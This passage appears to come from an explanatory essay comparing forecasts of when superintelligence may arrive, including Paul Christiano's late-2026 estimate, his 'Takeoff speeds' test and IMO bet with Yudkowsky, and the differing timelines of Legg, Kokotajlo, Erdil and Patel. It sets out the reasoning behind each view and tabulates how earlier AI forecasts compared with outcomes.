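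Neither a waiver nor an American law would bind Chinese developers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He thinks it would therefore probably require a deal with China. The AI Futures Project would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

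In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the US must be prepared to use threats to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. If Salib is right, those aims conflict, because the controls protect the lead that China would want the US to give up.

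## How does the forecast compare with Christiano's earlier views and with others'?

Christiano has changed his dates much more than his account of what would happen. In 2023 he already thought the last steps to extremely powerful AI might take only weeks or months, but he gave just a 15% chance of reaching it by 2030. Mowshowitz writes that, except for the timing, the world Christiano described in November is remarkably close to the one he might have described a decade ago. Other forecasters looking at the same events still disagree widely, with one expecting superintelligence in 2027 and another expecting full automation to take until about 2040.

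### The test in "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" discussed the years just before very powerful AI arrives. He expected a "slow takeoff", which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, whereas at its usual rate of about 3%, the world economy takes more than 23 years to double.

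Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect, so the economy should speed up before the most powerful systems exist. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, expecting weaker systems to improve themselves first, but more slowly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected a sudden takeoff, answered the essay passage by passage in a debate published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). His main objection was that 95% of a technology often has far less than 95% of its effect. Chimpanzees, he argued, have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano's essay had already answered this example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas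 developers will make every generation of AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation and slow institutions would keep useful AI from affecting output much. Even if AI could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients would still have to wait for trials and approvals. He therefore expected economic growth to stay near its trend until AI suddenly killed everyone.

Christiano's 2026 forecast is hard to reconcile with his own test if superintelligence transforms the economy quickly. If superintelligence arrived in November 2027 and the first one-year doubling of output started a year later, output would have to double between November 2024 and November 2028 to pass the test. If it grew by 3% in each of the first two years, it would need to grow by about 37% in each of the other two. The forecast could still pass if factories and power stations took so long to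 build that output grew for several years before doubling within a single year.

Christiano never treated a slow takeoff as certain. In early 2022 he put the chance of a "hard takeoff" at 30%, so a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year doesn't by itself contradict his earlier view. But the remaining two-thirds includes intelligence explosions that begin in 2028 or 2029, and many of those would also fail the test for a slow takeoff. Unless he expects the economy to respond slowly, he can hardly still be 70% confident that takeoff would be slow without a deliberate slowdown.

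The economy could fail the test even if AI advanced without sudden jumps. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI can develop gradually and have little effect on total output until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output today and that amount grows tenfold every year. It would reach 1% of today's output after one year, 10% after two and 100% after three. Total output would double within about a year, after growing by only a quarter over the previous four years. If AI's output tripled every year instead, the economy would pass the test.

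So far, AI has not visibly changed economic output, which is closer to Yudkowsky's prediction than to Christiano's. But Christiano was right that weaker systems would be useful and widely noticed well before superintelligence.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for an earlier event on which their predictions differed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, who try to solve six problems over two days. They differed on how likely it was that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025.

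Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records final probabilities of 8% from him and at least 16% from Yudkowsky. Christiano had started below 4% but raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, since some years' problems suit a machine and AI would have four attempts. He gave 4% to AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google both reached gold at the International Math Olympiad. Each scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Christiano accepted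 that Yudkowsky had won.

Christiano was narrowly right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest International Mathematical Olympiad problem by 2025. A Google DeepMind system solved problem 6 in 2024, but that was an algebra problem. Problem 3 was combinatorics that year, so Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem pointed to problem 3, which the system failed. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

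Yudkowsky had also considered a gold medal unlikely, but he gave it twice the probability Christiano did, so Christiano awarded him one "bit" of credit. Christiano first suggested that people who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, but he withdrew this as too strong because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

Christiano wrote down in advance how his forecasts would change if AI won a gold medal. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The changes would be smaller if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

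He also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is gradual in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. The same caution applies to the comparison he made in Toronto, since machine learning is one of the most crowded fields.

### The dates he gave in 2023

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere (a vast structure around the Sun that collects its energy) by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. He said he hadn't revisited these numbers for six to nine months, and that they were "pretty made up". Other estimates he gave in the interview implied about 60% by 2040, and he said he did not know which figure he would endorse on reflection.

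He had doubts about 2030 because AI would need to be able to do human jobs within three or four years, and he saw no trend from which to predict that. He thought even a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute had about a 50% chance of still needing a lot of work before companies could use it in many jobs. He expected the rest to take a couple of years once AI could do human jobs, but only weeks or months once it could do literally all human mental work.

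Three or four years from that interview is roughly now to late 2027. So in 2023 Christiano gave about a 15% chance, perhaps a little more, that AI would be doing human jobs by then. He now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by about the same date. His estimate has at least doubled, even though superintelligence is harder to reach. Part of the increase is because he lowered his 2023 numbers to allow for a deliberate slowdown, while the November estimate assumes there won't be one.

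### Other forecasts from November 2026

Some forecasts that sound more confident than Christiano's are about less capable AI. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. That is far below superintelligence. If Legg is right, about half of those cases would have to lead to superintelligence before 2028 for Christiano's estimate to hold.

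Patel announced a change of mind on 13 November and now expects superintelligence by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away. When a reader objected that AI was not doing ordinary office work in their own job, Patel agreed that it is wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn.

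Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Patel that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, but might come in 2028 or 2029. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence was 2027 when the project published its scenario *AI 2027*. It later moved to 2029, partly because of METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Probability |
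|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | November 2027 | about 33% |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | End of 2027 | just over 50% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | The same intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | about 20% |
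| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | expects it, no number |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |

Christiano's estimate is close to Kokotajlo's when both cover the same period. If the chance stayed at one in three for a second year, the total would be about 56% by November 2028, nearly three times Erdil's 20%. Erdil and Kokotajlo nevertheless agreed that the gap between their own estimates is not huge, and that a serious plan is needed even at the lower number.

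### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Erdil's main reason is that he doubts the feedback loop could keep going for long on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. AI can create new mathematics problems and check its own answers, but the results of drug trials and customers' reactions to products have to come from the real world.

Erdil describes such an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the earlier pace. Getting from 2 to 20 would take more than three further doublings, and nobody has observed any of them. Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, considered smaller figures on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, calling even three years of progress a lot and comparing five years to the jump from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos 5. Compressing that much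 progress would mean overcoming what Greenblatt called "a huge amount of diminishing returns in research".

If the loop is weak, AI must improve mainly through more chips, more data and experience in the world, all of which take time to accumulate. That makes a later date for full automation plausible even if today's models are very good. Erdil held long timelines well before this year's debate. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he agreed that his expected wait was about three times as long as a colleague's. The colleague thought Anthropic's Dario Amodei might expect a wait about a third as long as the colleague's own.

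Erdil is right that the evidence for 20 times the normal pace is thin, and this is a good reason to give the one-year scenario less than even odds. It is a weaker reason to feel safe until 2040, because full automation presumably includes the last and most awkward jobs, and AI could be extremely powerful years before those are automated. Steady progress could also produce AI that does years of specialist work by the early 2030s without an intelligence explosion.

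### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most people who made forecasts about AI in the past 18 months underestimated its progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

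| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
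| AI solves an open problem like a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gave only a 7% chance of such a mathematical result by the end of 2027. Todd had wrongly expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. Todd had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

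Greenblatt also seems to have been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times, an increase three to six times as large as Greenblatt expected, though METR's uncertainty is wide enough that the top of Greenblatt's range may still prove right.

Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio holds for longer forecasts, OpenAI's September prediction that AI might be able to do all of AI research within 18 months implies a date between early 2028 and early 2031. Christiano's one-year scenario requires that capability by about May 2027.

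*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed superintelligence at the end of 2027. It has been one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. At that rate, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. A speed-up could bring it forward, and Mowshowitz considers METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario.

### Why past underestimates don't give a date

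Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would reach particular benchmark scores, revenues and mathematical proofs. This suggests that superintelligence will arrive earlier than they expected, but they still can't work out when, because none of these results measures how much progress is still needed. There is also no track record for the step from AI that does all AI research to AI that outperforms people at almost everything.

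The misses are also less independent than their number suggests. They come from the same 18 months, and many reflect a single mistake. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. Someone who now shortens the timeline in an up-to-date forecast because older forecasts underestimated the pace of progress may be correcting the same error twice.

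Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their worst errors were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Superintelligence would also have to be better than people at nearly everything else, so their record is least informative about the abilities that today's models lack.

Christiano's estimate will be hard to judge even after a year. Erdil's 20% chance of superintelligence before 2029 works out to about 10% for the first year if spread evenly. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of November 2027, Erdil will have given that outcome 90% and Christiano 67%, which favours Erdil by a factor of only about 1.3. If it has arrived by then, that will favour Christiano by a factor of 3.3.
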